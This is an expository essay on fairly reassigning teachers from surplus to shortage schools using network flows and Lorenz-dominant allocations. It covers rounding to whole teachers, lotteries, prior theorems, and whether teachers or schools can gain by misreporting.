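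The transfer problem has the same form, with shortage schools in place of workers and w in place of worth, but the minimum has a different meaning. The two productive workers must get at least 18 because they could leave, while d2 and d3 must bear at least three vacancies because no transfer can bring them more than two teachers. Dutta and Ray divided a fixed total, but an authority may leave more vacancies than necessary, so Mishra and colleagues extend the proof to cover that case.

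The result requires supermodularity. Dutta and Ray give a four-person game without it in which the egalitarian allocation, (1, 2, 3, 4), is in the core but does not dominate every other core allocation. The theory also does not cover the constraint 2x + y ≥ 30, under which no dominant vector exists. That constraint counts one school's vacancies twice, so it does not set a minimum for any group's total.

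Several researchers arrived at the idea independently. Megiddo had already proposed the algorithm for network flows, but used it to find worst-first solutions and did not consider Lorenz dominance. According to Frank and Murota, Arthur Veinott proved in 1971 that a simpler kind of network has a dominant flow. Their survey of the early papers shows that Dutta and Ray cited none of this work, and that Megiddo did not cite Veinott.

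*Random Matching Under Dichotomous Preferences* (Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2004) applied the approach to matching. It studies two groups of people, each of whom finds some members of the other group acceptable and is indifferent among them. The fractions here are each person's probability of being matched. Suppose two men accept only one woman, a third man accepts her and a second woman, and both women accept all three men. The third man is then matched for certain, and the other two each have a one-half chance. As Mishra and colleagues explain, the probabilities come from Dutta and Ray's algorithm, and together they are Lorenz dominant.

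Bogomolnaia and Moulin's model differs from the transfer problem in three important ways. Nobody in the model belongs to an employer that limits how many people can leave. The model also equalises what people receive rather than what they still lack. In the three-school example, equalising arrivals would send two-thirds of a teacher to each shortage school. The remaining shortages would be 1/3, 7/3 and 4/3, which is far less even than (1, 3/2, 3/2), because d2 lacked three times as many teachers as d1 at the start. Finally, a person can receive something with probability one half, but assigning half a teacher makes sense only if the authority is willing to hold a lottery.

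### Computing time

A few maximum flows are enough to compute Dutta and Ray's solution for the transfer problem, without calculating w for every group. Calculating every w would be hopeless, because 30 shortage schools already form more than a billion groups. The transfer problem is therefore a counterexample to the claim in *Fair Core Imputations for the Assignment Game* (2024) that nobody can compute the solution efficiently for any nontrivial natural game.

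The search starts with the average for all the schools, which is 4/3 in the example, and tests whether the authority can reduce every shortage to that level. School d1 would need no teachers, d2 would need 5/3 and d3 would need 2/3, a total of 7/3, but the maximum flow is only 2. The bottleneck identifies d2 and d3 as the group whose needs are too large, and their average is 3/2. At this level they need 3/2 and 1/2, which a flow of 2 can meet, so the first round ends after two tests. In general, each failed test leads to a smaller group with a higher average, so a round takes no more tests than there are schools. *Discrete Decreasing Minimization, Part I* (Frank and Murota, 2018) uses this type of search, the Newton–Dinkelbach method, for the whole-number problem.

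Megiddo published an efficient algorithm in 1977, in *A good algorithm for lexicographically optimal flows in multi-terminal networks*. Its running time grows with the fifth power of the size of the network, so it could take 32 times as long on a network twice the size. Later methods reuse the work from one flow computation in the next. Mishra and colleagues cite a 1989 algorithm by Gallo, Grigoriadis and Tarjan that finds the whole fractional solution in about the time needed to compute a single maximum flow. For a network with V nodes and E links, *Egalitarian Resource Sharing Over Multiple Rounds* gives a running-time bound proportional to V × E × log(V²/E).

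This is manageable for a real school system. Suppose each of the 19,502 teachers in West Bengal's empty schools named three of the state's 6,769 single-teacher schools. The network would have about 30,000 nodes and 89,000 links, and the bound would be about 36 billion steps times a constant. An ordinary computer can do that in minutes, or in hours if the constant is large.

Computer scientists have since found much faster methods for very large networks. *Maximum Flow and Minimum-Cost Flow in Almost-Linear Time* (Chen, Kyng and colleagues, 2022) gave the first algorithm whose running time grows almost in proportion to the number of links. The algorithm can also minimise a sum of convex costs on the links to high accuracy. An authority could therefore skip the rounds and minimise the sum of squared shortages, which has the dominant vector as its only solution. The 2022 algorithm uses random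 choices, but *From Incremental Transitive Cover to Strongly Polynomial Maximum Flow* (2025) describes a later one that is almost as fast without them. *Maximum Flow Without the Outer IPM* (Li and Wice, 2026) reaches almost-linear time without the interior-point method that formed the outer loop of the earlier algorithms.

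## Rounding to whole people

The fairest split for the three-school example, (1, 3/2, 3/2), is easy to round because either d2 or d3 can have the extra vacancy. Rounding is harder in larger problems, because a rounded vector may require sending teachers to schools they don't accept.

### A rounding that fails

Mishra and colleagues show the difficulty with seven shortage schools, each short of five teachers. Five teachers are willing to move, and the surpluses are large enough for all of them to leave:

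| Surplus school | Surplus | Teacher | Accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 1 | t1 | d1, d2 |
| s2 | 2 | t2 | d1, d2, d3, d4, d5 |
| s2 | 2 | t3 | d1, d2, d3, d4, d5 |
| s3 | 2 | t4 | d6 |
| s3 | 2 | t5 | d6, d7 |

Schools d1 to d5 can get at most three teachers between them, so at least 22 of their 25 vacancies must stay unfilled, an average of 4.4 per school. No other group of schools has a higher average. Schools d6 and d7 can get two teachers between them, which leaves them with eight vacancies. The fairest split therefore has shortages of 4.4 at each of the first five schools and 4 at each of the other two.

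Rounding 4.4 to the nearest whole number would require five teachers for schools d1 to d5, but only three teachers are willing to move to any of those schools. Rounding up at every school would prevent three willing teachers from moving. An authority could reach the correct total by leaving five vacancies at two of those five schools and four at the other three. But if it chose (5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4), schools d3, d4 and d5 would need one teacher each, and only t2 and t3 are willing to move to them.

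The authority can achieve the vector (5, 4, 4, 4, 5, 4, 4) by sending teacher t1 to d2, t2 to d3, t3 to d4, t4 to d6 and t5 to d7. It can leave the two extra vacancies at any pair of the first five schools except d1 and d2, since t1 has to go to one of those two. Nine of the ten pairs work, so an arbitrary choice would usually succeed in this example, but with thousands of schools the authority needs a method.

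### Finding a rounding that works

The second stage of Mishra and colleagues' algorithm extends the flow network. For each group of schools whose shortages the first stage fixed together, they add a new node, and every school in the group passes its incoming teachers on to that node. The new parts have these limits:

- The node's capacity is the number of teachers the group gets in the fairest split. This is always a whole number, even when the number for each school is not.
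- The link from each school to the node has a lower and an upper bound. It must carry at least the school's ideal number of teachers rounded down, and at most that number rounded up.

In the example, the ideal number is 0.6 for each of d1 to d5, so each of their links can carry between 0 and 1, and their node can take 3. It is 1 for each of d6 and d7, so each of their links must carry 1, and their node can take 2.

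The lower bounds prevent some uneven roundings. Suppose four teachers are willing to go to any of three schools with equal shortages, so the ideal is 4/3 of a teacher per school. An upper bound of 2 alone would allow the schools to receive 2, 2 and 0. With a lower bound of 1 as well, they must receive 2, 1 and 1 in some order.

The fairest split satisfies all these limits and fills every new node. The integrality theorem for network flows then guarantees that some whole-number flow does so too. One way to prove it is to remove the fractions loop by loop:

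1. Take a flow that satisfies the limits and fills the new nodes, and look only at the links that carry a fractional amount.
2. The total leaving the source is a whole number, and so is the total reaching each new node. At every other node, the flow in equals the flow out. So no node can have just one fractional link, and anyone who follows these links from node to node, ignoring their direction, must eventually complete a loop.
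3. Push extra flow around the loop. The flow rises on links that point in the direction of travel and falls on links that point the other way, and every node stays in balance.
4. Stop as soon as the flow on some link reaches a whole number. All the bounds are whole numbers, so no link can have gone past one.
5. Look for another loop. Each round leaves fewer fractional links, so eventually none remain.

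Suppose the fractional flow sends 0.6 of t1 to d1 and 0.4 to d2, and d2 also gets 0.2 of a teacher from s2. One loop runs from t1 through d1 to the new node, then backwards through d2 to t1. Pushing 0.4 of a teacher around this loop sends all of t1 to d1 and leaves d2 with 0.2. Later loops turn the remaining fractions into whole numbers.

Any standard maximum-flow program that accepts lower bounds will find a whole-number solution, so the second stage takes only one more flow computation and the authority doesn't have to trace these loops itself.

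### Why the rounded vector is dominant

The rounded vector must also Lorenz dominate every other whole-number vector the authority could achieve. To prove this, we put the schools in the order in which the first stage fixed their shortages and divide them into blocks. Each group is usually its own block. But if neighbouring groups have ideal shortages that lie between the same two whole numbers, as 4.6 and 4.3 do, we merge them into one block, because rounding could leave a school in the later group with more vacancies than one in the earlier group.

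Each block then contains at most two different rounded shortages, c and c + 1, and no school has more vacancies than a school in an earlier block. We sort the rounded vector and any alternative whole-number vector from largest to smallest.

1. At the end of each block, the running total of the rounded vector is the same as in the fairest split, because rounding preserved each group's total. The rival's running total is at least as large there, because the fairest split dominates every achievable vector.
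2. Within a block, every entry of the rival is either at least c + 1 or at most c, because it is a whole number. The entries are in decreasing order, so any that are c + 1 or more come before the rest.
3. As long as the rival's entries are c + 1 or more, they are at least as large as the rounded ones. The rival's running total was no smaller at the start of the block, so it remains no smaller.
4. Once the rival's entries are c or less, they are no larger than the rounded ones, so any lead in its running total can only shrink. By step 1, the rival is not behind at the end of the block, so it cannot have been behind earlier.

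The rival's running total is therefore never smaller than the rounded vector's. Mishra and colleagues call this a single-crossing argument because, within a block, the rival's entries can go from above the rounded ones to below them but not back.

For example, the authority could send t1 and t2 to d1 and t3 to d2, leaving shortages of (3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 4, 4). The running totals are:

| Schools counted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
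|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded vector | 5 | 10 | 14 | 18 | 22 | 26 | 30 |
| Rival vector | 5 | 10 | 15 | 19 | 23 | 27 | 30 |

The rival's running total of vacancies is one higher than the rounded total from the third school through the sixth. The totals become equal at the last school, where the rival's entry is 3 and the rounded entry is 4.

Only step 2 requires the rival to be in whole numbers. In the three-school example, the rounded shortages at d2 and d3 are 1 and 2, which become (2, 1) after sorting. If teachers could be divided, the shortages would be (3/2, 3/2). The first fractional entry is smaller than the first rounded entry, but the second is larger, so the argument fails. It should fail here, because the fractional vector is more even.

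### Earlier theorems

The existence of a dominant vector in whole numbers follows from older work, although Mishra and colleagues describe it as a novel feature of their result. Veinott (1971) extended his theorem on dominant network flows to whole numbers in *Least d-Majorized Network Flows with Inventory and Statistical Applications*. According to Frank and Murota, his whole-number proof also starts with a continuous problem and then applies the integrality theorem. They consider the difference between Veinott's networks and Megiddo's "not really essential".

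Tamir (1995), in *Least Majorized Elements and Generalized Polymatroids*, proved a more general theorem. A generalized polymatroid is a set of vectors defined by a minimum and a maximum for the total of every group of entries. The minimums must be supermodular, and the maximums must have the opposite property, submodularity, which means that adding a member to a larger group raises the maximum by no more than adding it to a smaller group inside it. The two sets of limits must also be compatible. Tamir showed that if a generalized polymatroid is bounded and its limits are whole numbers, its whole-number vectors include one that is Lorenz dominant in the sense used here.

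The shortage vectors of a transfer problem form a set of this kind:

- The shortages of a group B must add up to at least w(B), and w is supermodular.
- No school can end with a larger shortage than it had at the start, so the group's shortages add up to at most β(B). Adding a school raises this maximum by the same amount for every group, which is enough for submodularity.
- For the limits to be compatible, removing schools from a group must not lower its minimum by more than its maximum. This is true because a group can never get more teachers by losing members.

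All the limits are whole numbers, and by the integrality theorem every whole-number vector within them corresponds to a transfer of whole teachers. The existence of a dominant transfer therefore follows from Tamir's theorem, which appeared 30 years before the paper on teachers. Mishra and colleagues do not cite Tamir, Veinott or any of Frank and Murota's papers.

They also ask a broader question: whether the core of a convex game in which every group's worth is a whole number always contains a whole-number allocation that dominates all the others. Mishra and colleagues answer yes for games that come from flow networks. The answer is also yes for every such game under the older theory. Frank and Murota say that experts had long known the underlying theorem, although they had trouble finding its origin. They derive it from a result on convex costs in a 1985 report by Groenevelt.

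Even Frank and Murota wrote that nobody had investigated the whole-number version of Megiddo's problem, although their own survey describes Veinott's result.

The main contribution of the 2025 paper is therefore to apply existing theory to teacher reassignment. It shows that limits on how many teachers each school can release fit that theory, and the second stage of its method needs only standard software. It also examines whether teachers would report their acceptable schools truthfully, which the older optimisation theory did not cover.

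The older theory also provides a simple test for a proposed transfer that already moves as many teachers as possible. Frank and Murota prove that the transfer's shortage vector is dominant exactly when the authority cannot shift a vacancy from one school to another that has at least two fewer. Shortages of (3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 4, 4) fail the test because sending t2 to d3 instead of d1 shifts a vacancy from d3 to d1. The result, (4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 4, 4), passes because no two schools' shortages differ by more than one.

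Repeating such shifts always leads to a dominant vector, because each one lowers the sum of squared shortages by at least two. However, a single shift may require several teachers to change places, so an office would still need a flow program to check whether it is possible.

### Choosing between dominant vectors

When teachers are divisible, the fairest vector is unique. With whole teachers, the seven-school example has nine dominant vectors, which the authority can produce with 24 different transfers. Frank and Murota prove that in problems with this structure, every dominant vector takes each school's shortage from the fairest divisible vector and rounds it up or down, so a school's shortage differs by at most one between any two dominant vectors.

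They also describe how the dominant vectors are related. Each one rounds up the shortages of a set of schools, and these sets form a matroid. This means that if a school is in one set but not in a second, some school from the second can replace it in the first, and the result is again one of the sets. For example, {d1, d3} and {d2, d4} are both possible. Replacing d3 with d2 would give {d1, d2}, which is impossible, but replacing it with d4 gives {d1, d4}, which is possible.

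This structure makes it easy to add a secondary criterion. Suppose the authority wants to leave the extra vacancies at large schools, where one missing teacher is a smaller share of the staff. It can go through the schools from largest to smallest, giving each an extra vacancy whenever a dominant vector allows this together with the choices already made. If d1, d2 and d3 are the largest, in that order, then d1 gets an extra vacancy, d2 cannot have one as well, and d3 gets the other. In a matroid, this greedy procedure always finds the best set. The secondary criterion only partly answers the objection that Lorenz dominance ignores school size, because size affects only the choice between equally even vectors.

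Because people can't be divided, the authority may also have to treat identical schools differently. Schools d3, d4 and d5 have the same shortage, and the same two teachers accept them. Their shortages could stay equal only if none of them got a teacher, but then d1 and d2 would get three teachers between them, which is less even overall. So in every dominant vector, at least one of d3, d4 and d5 has five vacancies and at least one has four.

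### Lotteries

An authority can give identical schools equal chances by holding a lottery. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Efficient Allocation of Individuals to Positions*, studied how to give people chances of different posts and then turn those chances into definite assignments. But if each person has a separate draw, too many people may win the same post. Drawing for one person at a time doesn't easily solve this, because each result changes the chances the remaining people must have, and the correct adjustment depends on everyone still waiting.

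Their solution also removes fractions loop by loop, but it picks the direction of each change at random. Suppose the numbers on a loop can change by at most a in one direction and b in the other before one of them reaches a limit. They move by a in the first direction with probability b/(a + b), and by b in the second with probability a/(a + b). The expected change is zero, so everyone keeps the chances they started with. Hylland and Zeckhauser credit Birkhoff (1946) and von Neumann (1953) with earlier proofs that such lotteries exist.

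The same procedure works in the extended transfer network. In the loop through t1, d1 and d2, the flow can change by 0.4 in either direction, so the authority tosses a coin. One result makes d1 certain to get a teacher and lowers d2's chance to 20%, and the other does the reverse. Each school still has a 60% chance overall. Since no adjustment breaks the limits, the lottery always ends in a dominant transfer, and each school's expected shortage equals its ideal shortage. Frank and Murota prove more generally that the ideal vector is always a weighted average of dominant whole-number vectors.

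If the authority gave the nine dominant vectors equal weight in its random choice, d1 and d2 would each have a two-thirds chance of getting a teacher, while d3, d4 and d5 would each have a five-ninths chance. To give all five a 60% chance, it should choose a vector in which d1 and d2 both get a teacher one time in five, instead of one time in three.

Each teacher's chance of moving depends on which fractional flow the authority starts from. Of the two flows that produced the fairest split in the three-school example, one gives t2 and t3 each an even chance of moving, while the other always moves t3 and never t2. An authority that wants to treat the two teachers equally has to choose the first flow.

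A lottery can equalise chances, but the outcomes may still be unequal. In Bogomolnaia and Moulin's matching example, one of the two men with equal chances ends up alone. One of three identical schools may likewise be left with an extra vacancy by chance. If the authority repeats the exercise the next year, that school starts with a larger shortage, so the procedure will tend to favour it as long as willing teachers are available.

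A lottery can also be inefficient when every possible result is Pareto efficient. Hylland and Zeckhauser give an example with three posts and three people. Two people value the posts at 100, 10 and 0, and the third values them at 100, 80 and 0. If they choose in random order, each has a one-third chance of getting each post, and their expected values are about 37, 37 and 60. If the third person took the second post and the others tossed a coin for the first, their expected values would all rise, to 50, 50 and 80.

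A lottery over posts can miss opportunities to make people better off when they value some acceptable posts more than others. Hylland and Zeckhauser's remedy is to give people budgets of artificial money and let them buy chances of posts. The problem cannot arise among teachers with trichotomous preferences, who value all their acceptable schools equally. Real teachers probably don't, so a lottery that is efficient in the model could still be inefficient in practice.

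### When fractions would allow more exchanges

Moving only whole people makes the shortages in a transfer problem less even, but it does not reduce the number of moves. In the seven-school example, the equivalent of five teachers moves whether or not teachers can be divided between schools. In some other exchange problems, requiring whole units does reduce the number of moves.

Chandramouli and Sethuraman (2020), in *A note on the rationing of divisible and indivisible goods*, consider three participants who each have one unit to exchange with either of the others. They could be three hospitals that are each willing to swap one nurse. If the units are divisible, each pair can exchange half a unit, so each hospital exchanges one unit and the total is 3. With whole nurses, only one pair can swap, so the total is 2. A fair lottery chooses each pair with probability one third, so each hospital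 exchanges 2/3 of a unit on average instead of 1.

The loop argument fails here because the loop has three links. To keep each hospital's total constant, the amounts exchanged must alternately rise and fall around the loop. With three links, the amounts on two neighbouring links would have to change in the same direction, which would change the total at the hospital between them. In a two-sided network, every loop has an even number of links, so the amounts can always alternate.

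Chandramouli and Sethuraman solve the divisible case by creating a two-sided network with a copy of every participant on each side. They then average the exchanges of the two copies, which can produce half-units. For staff, the loss comes from allowing only two-way swaps. If one nurse could move from the first hospital to the second, one from the second to the third, and one from the third to the first, all three hospitals could take part.

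### Constraints that remove the guarantee

Additional limits on departures are often harmless. For example, a limit on the total number of teachers who leave a district's surplus schools would only add a link near the start of the network. But a limit on how many teachers arrive in a district can mean that no dominant transfer exists.

Suppose that schools d1, d2, d3 and d4 lack 3, 1, 2 and 2 teachers. Teachers p and q can both leave their present schools. Teacher p accepts d1 and d3, and q accepts d2 and d4. The dominant transfer sends p to d1 and q to d4, leaving shortages of (2, 1, 2, 1). Now suppose that d1 and d4 are in one district, d2 and d3 are in another, and each district may receive only one teacher. The dominant transfer would send two teachers to the same district, so the authority has only two ways to move both:

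| Transfer | Remaining shortages |
|---|---|
| p to d1, q to d2 | 2, 0, 2, 2 |
| p to d3, q to d4 | 3, 1, 1, 1 |

Neither vector dominates the other, as shown earlier. Moving fewer teachers would only increase the total shortage, so no dominant transfer exists.

Frank and Murota express the general point using M-convex sets. An M-convex set consists of all whole-number vectors with a given total that satisfy supermodular minimums for every group, and it always has a dominant vector. The shortages that remain after moving as many teachers as possible form an M-convex set, and so do the vectors of the same total that respect the district limits. The authority needs a vector in both sets, but the intersection of two M-convex sets may have no dominant vector.

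Another example from Frank and Murota shows that lotteries can also fail to work as intended. The district limits stay the same, but d1 starts out lacking two teachers instead of three. Sending p to d3 and q to d4 leaves shortages of (2, 1, 1, 1), which dominates the alternative, (1, 0, 2, 2). If teachers were divisible, a half-and-half mixture of the two transfers would reduce the largest shortage to 3/2. But a lottery with that average would have to choose the inferior transfer half the time.

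An authority with such limits can still reduce the worst shortage first. *Fair Integral Flows* (Frank and Murota, 2019) gives an efficient algorithm for finding the worst-first whole-number flow on any chosen set of links. *Fair Integral Submodular Flows* (Frank and Murota, 2020) extends the method to a broader class of problems that includes intersections of two M-convex sets. However, when no dominant vector exists, putting the worst shortage first is a value judgement.

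## Who can gain by misreporting

The algorithm for finding a dominant transfer treats the teachers' lists as true, though some teachers may submit false ones to get a better post. Mishra and colleagues assume that the office knows where each teacher works and how many teachers each school has and needs, but must ask each teacher which schools she would accept. They prove that no teacher can gain by giving a false list, provided the office breaks ties in a suitable way.

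### Why a false list does not help a teacher

Ties matter because several transfers can be dominant. Mishra and colleagues have the office put all conceivable assignments in a strict order before anyone reports. Once the lists arrive, the office finds the dominant transfers and picks the one that comes first in its order. (Their formal definition orders only assignments that send every teacher to a shortage school, so it needs a small extension to cover teachers who stay.)

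Suppose teacher t reports truthfully and the resulting transfer, σ, leaves her at her current school. Suppose also that some false list would have led to a different transfer, σ′, that moves her to a school she truly finds acceptable.

1. The office could have chosen σ′ under the true lists, because it sends t to a school on her true list and nobody else's list has changed.
2. It could also have chosen σ under the false list, because t stays put in σ, and a teacher can stay whatever she reports.
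3. Under the true lists σ was dominant, so it dominates σ′. Under the false list σ′ was dominant, so it dominates σ. The two transfers therefore leave the same shortages once sorted, and both are dominant under either list.
4. So the office's order decided between them both times. But a fixed order cannot put σ before σ′ in one case and after it in the other, so no such false list exists.

In the three-school example, suppose the dominant transfer sending t1 and t2 to d2 comes first in the office's order, so t3 stays at s2. She can delete schools from her list, but that transfer remains available and still comes first.

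The argument works for any fixed ranking of assignments, not just Lorenz dominance, as long as the lists affect which assignments are possible but not how the office ranks them. An authority could therefore weight shortages by school size, or put the worst shortage first when district limits rule out a dominant transfer, without giving teachers a reason to lie.

The same proof covers groups in which everyone gains by misreporting. With trichotomous preferences, a teacher gains only if she moves when she would otherwise have stayed. So every member of such a group would have stayed under the true lists, and steps 1 and 2 apply to all of them at once.

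However, a teacher who will move anyway can help a colleague by misreporting which schools she accepts. Suppose schools a and b each lack one teacher. Teacher p accepts both, q accepts only a and r accepts only b, and all three are free to leave. If the office gives priority to p, then q, then r, it sends p to b and q to a. If p leaves b off her list, the office sends her to a and r to b. She is just as happy with a as with b, but r now gets to move and q does not.

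### Ties that depend on the lists

The rule that favours the teacher with the shorter list, which t3 exploited earlier by claiming to accept only d2, fails at step 4. When t3 lists three schools, the office prefers to send t2 to d2. By dropping two acceptable schools and listing only d2, t3 changes the office's order so that it prefers to send her instead.

Favoring longer lists to reward flexibility doesn't solve the problem. Suppose now that t2 accepts only d2, while t3 accepts d2 and d3. The office picks t3. If t2 is more senior and adds d1 to her list, both lists have two schools and she moves to d2. She risks nothing by adding d1, because no dominant transfer sends anyone there.

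A tie-break can also fail to be strategy-proof even if it doesn't depend on the length of the lists. For example, an office might pick the transfer with the middle removal cost when three dominant transfers are available, and the cheaper one when there are two. In the original example, suppose that sending t3 to d2 is the cheapest option, sending t2 to d2 comes next and sending t3 to d3 costs the most. With true lists, the office sends t2 to d2. If t3 drops d3 from her list, only the two cheaper options remain, and the office sends her to d2.

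This rule violates contraction consistency, which requires a rule to keep its choice when some of the other options are removed. Mishra and colleagues point out that truthful reporting is safe under any rule that satisfies this condition when choosing among the dominant transfers. They describe the condition as more general than a fixed order, but the two are equivalent if the rule picks exactly one transfer from every possible set. We can then put x before y whenever the rule picks x from the pair. This order has no cycles, because the transfer picked from any three must also be picked over each of the other two in a pair.

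The office can use a fixed order for deciding who moves instead of an order of all possible assignments, which no office could write down for thousands of teachers. This is enough because a teacher doesn't mind which acceptable school she gets. The office can go through the teachers by seniority and use one flow computation to check whether each can move without raising the minimum sum of squared shortages, given the choices already made. If she can, the office requires her to move.

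Using the first dominant transfer that a flow program finds is riskier, because the program's choice may depend on the teachers' lists. A lottery is safe if the office draws the order of the teachers without regard to their lists, since truthful reporting is then best under every possible draw. The lottery that removes fractions loop by loop would need a separate proof that it is safe, because its odds come from a flow calculated from the lists.

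### When some acceptable posts are better than others

Most teachers probably do care which acceptable school they get. Suppose posts a and b each have one vacancy, and Devi and Esha would both accept either but prefer a. The dominant transfer fills both posts, so one of them, say Esha, gets b. If she reports that she accepts only a, the office can fill both posts only by sending her to a and Devi to b. If Devi had got b instead, she could have done the same.

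This rules out every strategy-proof mechanism that always fills as many posts as possible, however it breaks ties. *Assignment Maximization* (Afacan, Bó and Turhan, 2020) credits the impossibility to 2014 work by Piotr Krysta and colleagues, who offered a random mechanism that is strategy-proof and fills nearly as many posts as possible. Afacan, Bó and Turhan also note that the conflict disappears when people are indifferent among all the posts they accept.

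The standard strategy-proof procedures avoid the conflict by sometimes leaving posts empty. Suppose Devi prefers post a to post b and has the first claim on a, and Esha accepts only a. Deferred acceptance, top trading cycles and letting people choose in turn all give a to Devi, so Esha gets no new post and b stays vacant. A maximum mechanism would send Devi to b and Esha to a.

Part of Mishra and colleagues' result does survive when teachers rank their acceptable schools. Their proof shows that a teacher who would stay if she told the truth cannot get to any acceptable school by lying, and it does not matter how she ranks those schools. A false list can only replace one acceptable school with a better one. It is also a gamble, as the original example shows if both women accept both posts and the tie-break favours Devi:

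| | Esha lists a and b | Esha lists only a |
|---|---|---|
| Devi lists a and b | Devi gets a, Esha gets b | Devi gets b, Esha gets a |
| Devi lists only a | Devi gets a, Esha gets b | Devi gets a, Esha stays |

Devi is sure to get post a if she lists nothing else. If Esha expects this, her best response is to list both posts. They then end up where they would have been if Devi had chosen first. Afacan and colleagues prove that this happens for a class of maximum mechanisms that favour people in a fixed order and then carry out any trades that make someone better off and nobody worse off. When each person's report is a best response to the others', the outcome is the same as if people had chosen in turn in that order.

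Strategic reporting can therefore undo the advantage of a maximum mechanism. If Esha accepts only a, Devi's short list keeps Esha from moving and leaves b vacant. Afacan and colleagues show that under any maximum mechanism, a profitable lie never increases the number of people placed and sometimes reduces it. It can't increase the number because, as in step 1 above, any outcome it produces was already possible under the truth. They also show that as more people report sincerely, the number placed stays the same or rises.

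An authority that cares mainly about filling vacancies may find this reassuring, since its mechanism does no worse than letting people choose in turn and does better when some are honest. But honest people can end up with worse posts. If Devi lists both posts and Esha lists only a, Devi gets the post that both like less, even though the tie-break was supposed to favour her. An office that uses such a mechanism can truthfully tell teachers that listing every acceptable school will never prevent them from moving, but it should not tell them that a full list always gets them the best school they could have had.

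### Adding priorities

When people are indifferent between all acceptable places, a mechanism can also respect priorities. *Strategyproof Maximum Matching under Dichotomous Agent Preferences* (Aziz, Islam and Pápai, 2025) studies matching between people like this, such as parents looking for daycare, and institutions that rank everyone by priority. Its mechanism fills as many places as possible, is strategy-proof for the people, and ensures that nobody without a place has higher priority for an acceptable one than the person who got it. When people have strict preferences, respecting priorities can conflict with filling the most places.

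The mechanism treats each place as a separate institution and fills one at a time. It starts by looking for safe blocks. A safe block is a group of k places that exactly k of the remaining people accept, counting everyone who accepts at least one of them, with no smaller group of this kind inside it. Among the places in safe blocks, it takes the first in a fixed order and gives it to the person with the highest priority among those who accept it. If there is no safe block, it takes the first place in the fixed order that someone still accepts. One of their examples has four places and three people:

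| Place | People who accept it, highest priority first |
|---|---|
| w | Asha, Bala, Chitra |
| x | Asha, Bala, Chitra |
| y | Asha |
| z | Bala |

Filling the places in alphabetical order would give w to Asha and x to Bala. Chitra would then have nowhere to go, because she doesn't accept y or z. The mechanism instead gives y to Asha, because y and z are each a safe block. That leaves only Bala and Chitra for w and x, which now form a safe block, so Bala gets w and Chitra gets x.

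The mechanism is also non-bossy, which means that nobody can change other people's results while keeping her own place. This answers a question that earlier work by Aziz and Brandl left open. A person may still be able to help a friend by switching to another place she likes equally well.

An authority could not use this mechanism for teacher transfers without changing it. The mechanism does not limit how many people may leave the same employer, and it fills as many places as possible regardless of how evenly the remaining vacancies are spread.

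Aziz and colleagues prove that the institutions cannot gain by misreporting their rankings either, but only because they may not reject anyone. Suppose two institutions both prefer applicant 1 to applicant 2, and both applicants accept either institution. If institutions could reject applicants, the one that would get applicant 2 could declare her unacceptable, and the only way to fill both places would be to give it applicant 1. Esha's short list worked in the same way.

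### Schools that exaggerate

In the transfer problem a school cannot choose which teachers arrive, but it may be able to influence how many. Suppose schools A and B each lack two teachers, and two teachers would go to either. The dominant transfer sends one to each. If A claims to lack four, the figures before the transfer are 4 and 2, and the most even result comes from sending both teachers to A:

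| | A receives | B receives | True shortages afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reports a shortage of 2 | 1 | 1 | 1, 1 |
| A reports a shortage of 4 | 2 | 0 | 0, 2 |

No tie-breaking rule can prevent this, because the false claim leaves only one dominant transfer. Any rule that sends teachers where the shortage is greatest gives schools a reason to exaggerate their shortages. Mishra and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that surpluses and shortages are public knowledge.

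That assumption is reasonable if the law derives staffing targets from the number of pupils, but then someone has to check the enrolment figures. Under India's Schedule, the 61st pupil in classes one to five raises a school's target from two teachers to three, so a head teacher who adds one false name to a roll of 60 increases the school's shortage by one. A surplus school that wants to keep its extra teachers could do the same, but in the model surplus schools are indifferent to losing them and so have no such motive.

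### Equalising what institutions receive

A different idea of fairness removes the incentive to exaggerate. Yves Sprumont studied it in 1991 for a single divisible resource. *Strategy-proof market clearing mechanisms* (Szwagrzak, 2014) describes the model. Each participant has an ideal amount, called a peak, and on either side of the peak prefers amounts closer to it. Economists call such preferences single-peaked.

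Suppose an agency has ten hours of nursing time to divide among three clinics that want two, five and nine hours. The uniform rule gives every clinic the amount it wants up to a common ceiling, set so that the amounts add up to ten. Here the ceiling is four hours, so the clinics get two, four and four. If the agency had 20 hours and had to use them all, the rule would instead set a common floor of 5½ hours, and the clinics would get 5½, 5½ and 9.

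With ten hours to share, the third clinic still gets four if it claims to want 20. If it claims to want three, it gets three, which is further from its ideal. The first clinic already gets exactly what it wants. Chandramouli and Sethuraman report in their note on rationing that the uniform rule is strategy-proof even against groups, and that its allocation Lorenz dominates every other efficient allocation in amounts received.

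Under the uniform rule, schools A and B would get one teacher each even if A claimed to lack four. But the size of a school's shortage has little effect on how many teachers it gets. Suppose one school lacks six teachers, another lacks two, and four teachers are willing to go to either. The uniform rule sends two to each, which leaves shortages of four and zero. The Lorenz dominant transfer sends all four to the first school, which leaves two vacancies at each. I would choose the Lorenz dominant transfer if the authority can verify the figures, because the uniform rule leaves one school with all the vacancies.

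Bochet, İlkılıç, Moulin and Sethuraman (2012) extended the uniform rule to a network in *Balancing supply and demand under bilateral constraints*. Some participants want to give up part of a divisible good and others want more of it, but only linked pairs can trade. Their rule, the egalitarian transfer, splits the network into segments according to whether supply or demand is short. In each segment, everyone on the short side gets their ideal amount, and the rule makes transfers on the other side as equal as the links allow.

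Consider six hospitals that can share nursing hours:

| Hospital | Wants to | Linked to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Send 10 hours | X | Sends 4 |
| B | Send 10 hours | X | Sends 4 |
| C | Send 6 hours | X, Y, Z | Sends 6 |
| X | Receive 8 hours | A, B, C | Receives 8 |
| Y | Receive 9 hours | C | Receives 3 |
| Z | Receive 9 hours | C | Receives 3 |

Total supply and total demand are both 26 hours, but only 14 hours move. To find the segments, we look for the group of suppliers whose supply most exceeds the demand they can reach. That group is A and B, which have 20 hours to send but can reach only X, which demands eight. C's six hours all go to Y and Z, since any hour C sent to X would replace one that A or B could have sent.

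No hospital can gain by changing its own report. If A claims to have 20 hours to spare, A and B still send four hours each. If A hides its link to X, A sends nothing. Bochet and colleagues prove that, in general, no participant can gain by misreporting its ideal amount or its links. They also show that no other rule combines this property with efficiency and a version of equal treatment for equal participants.

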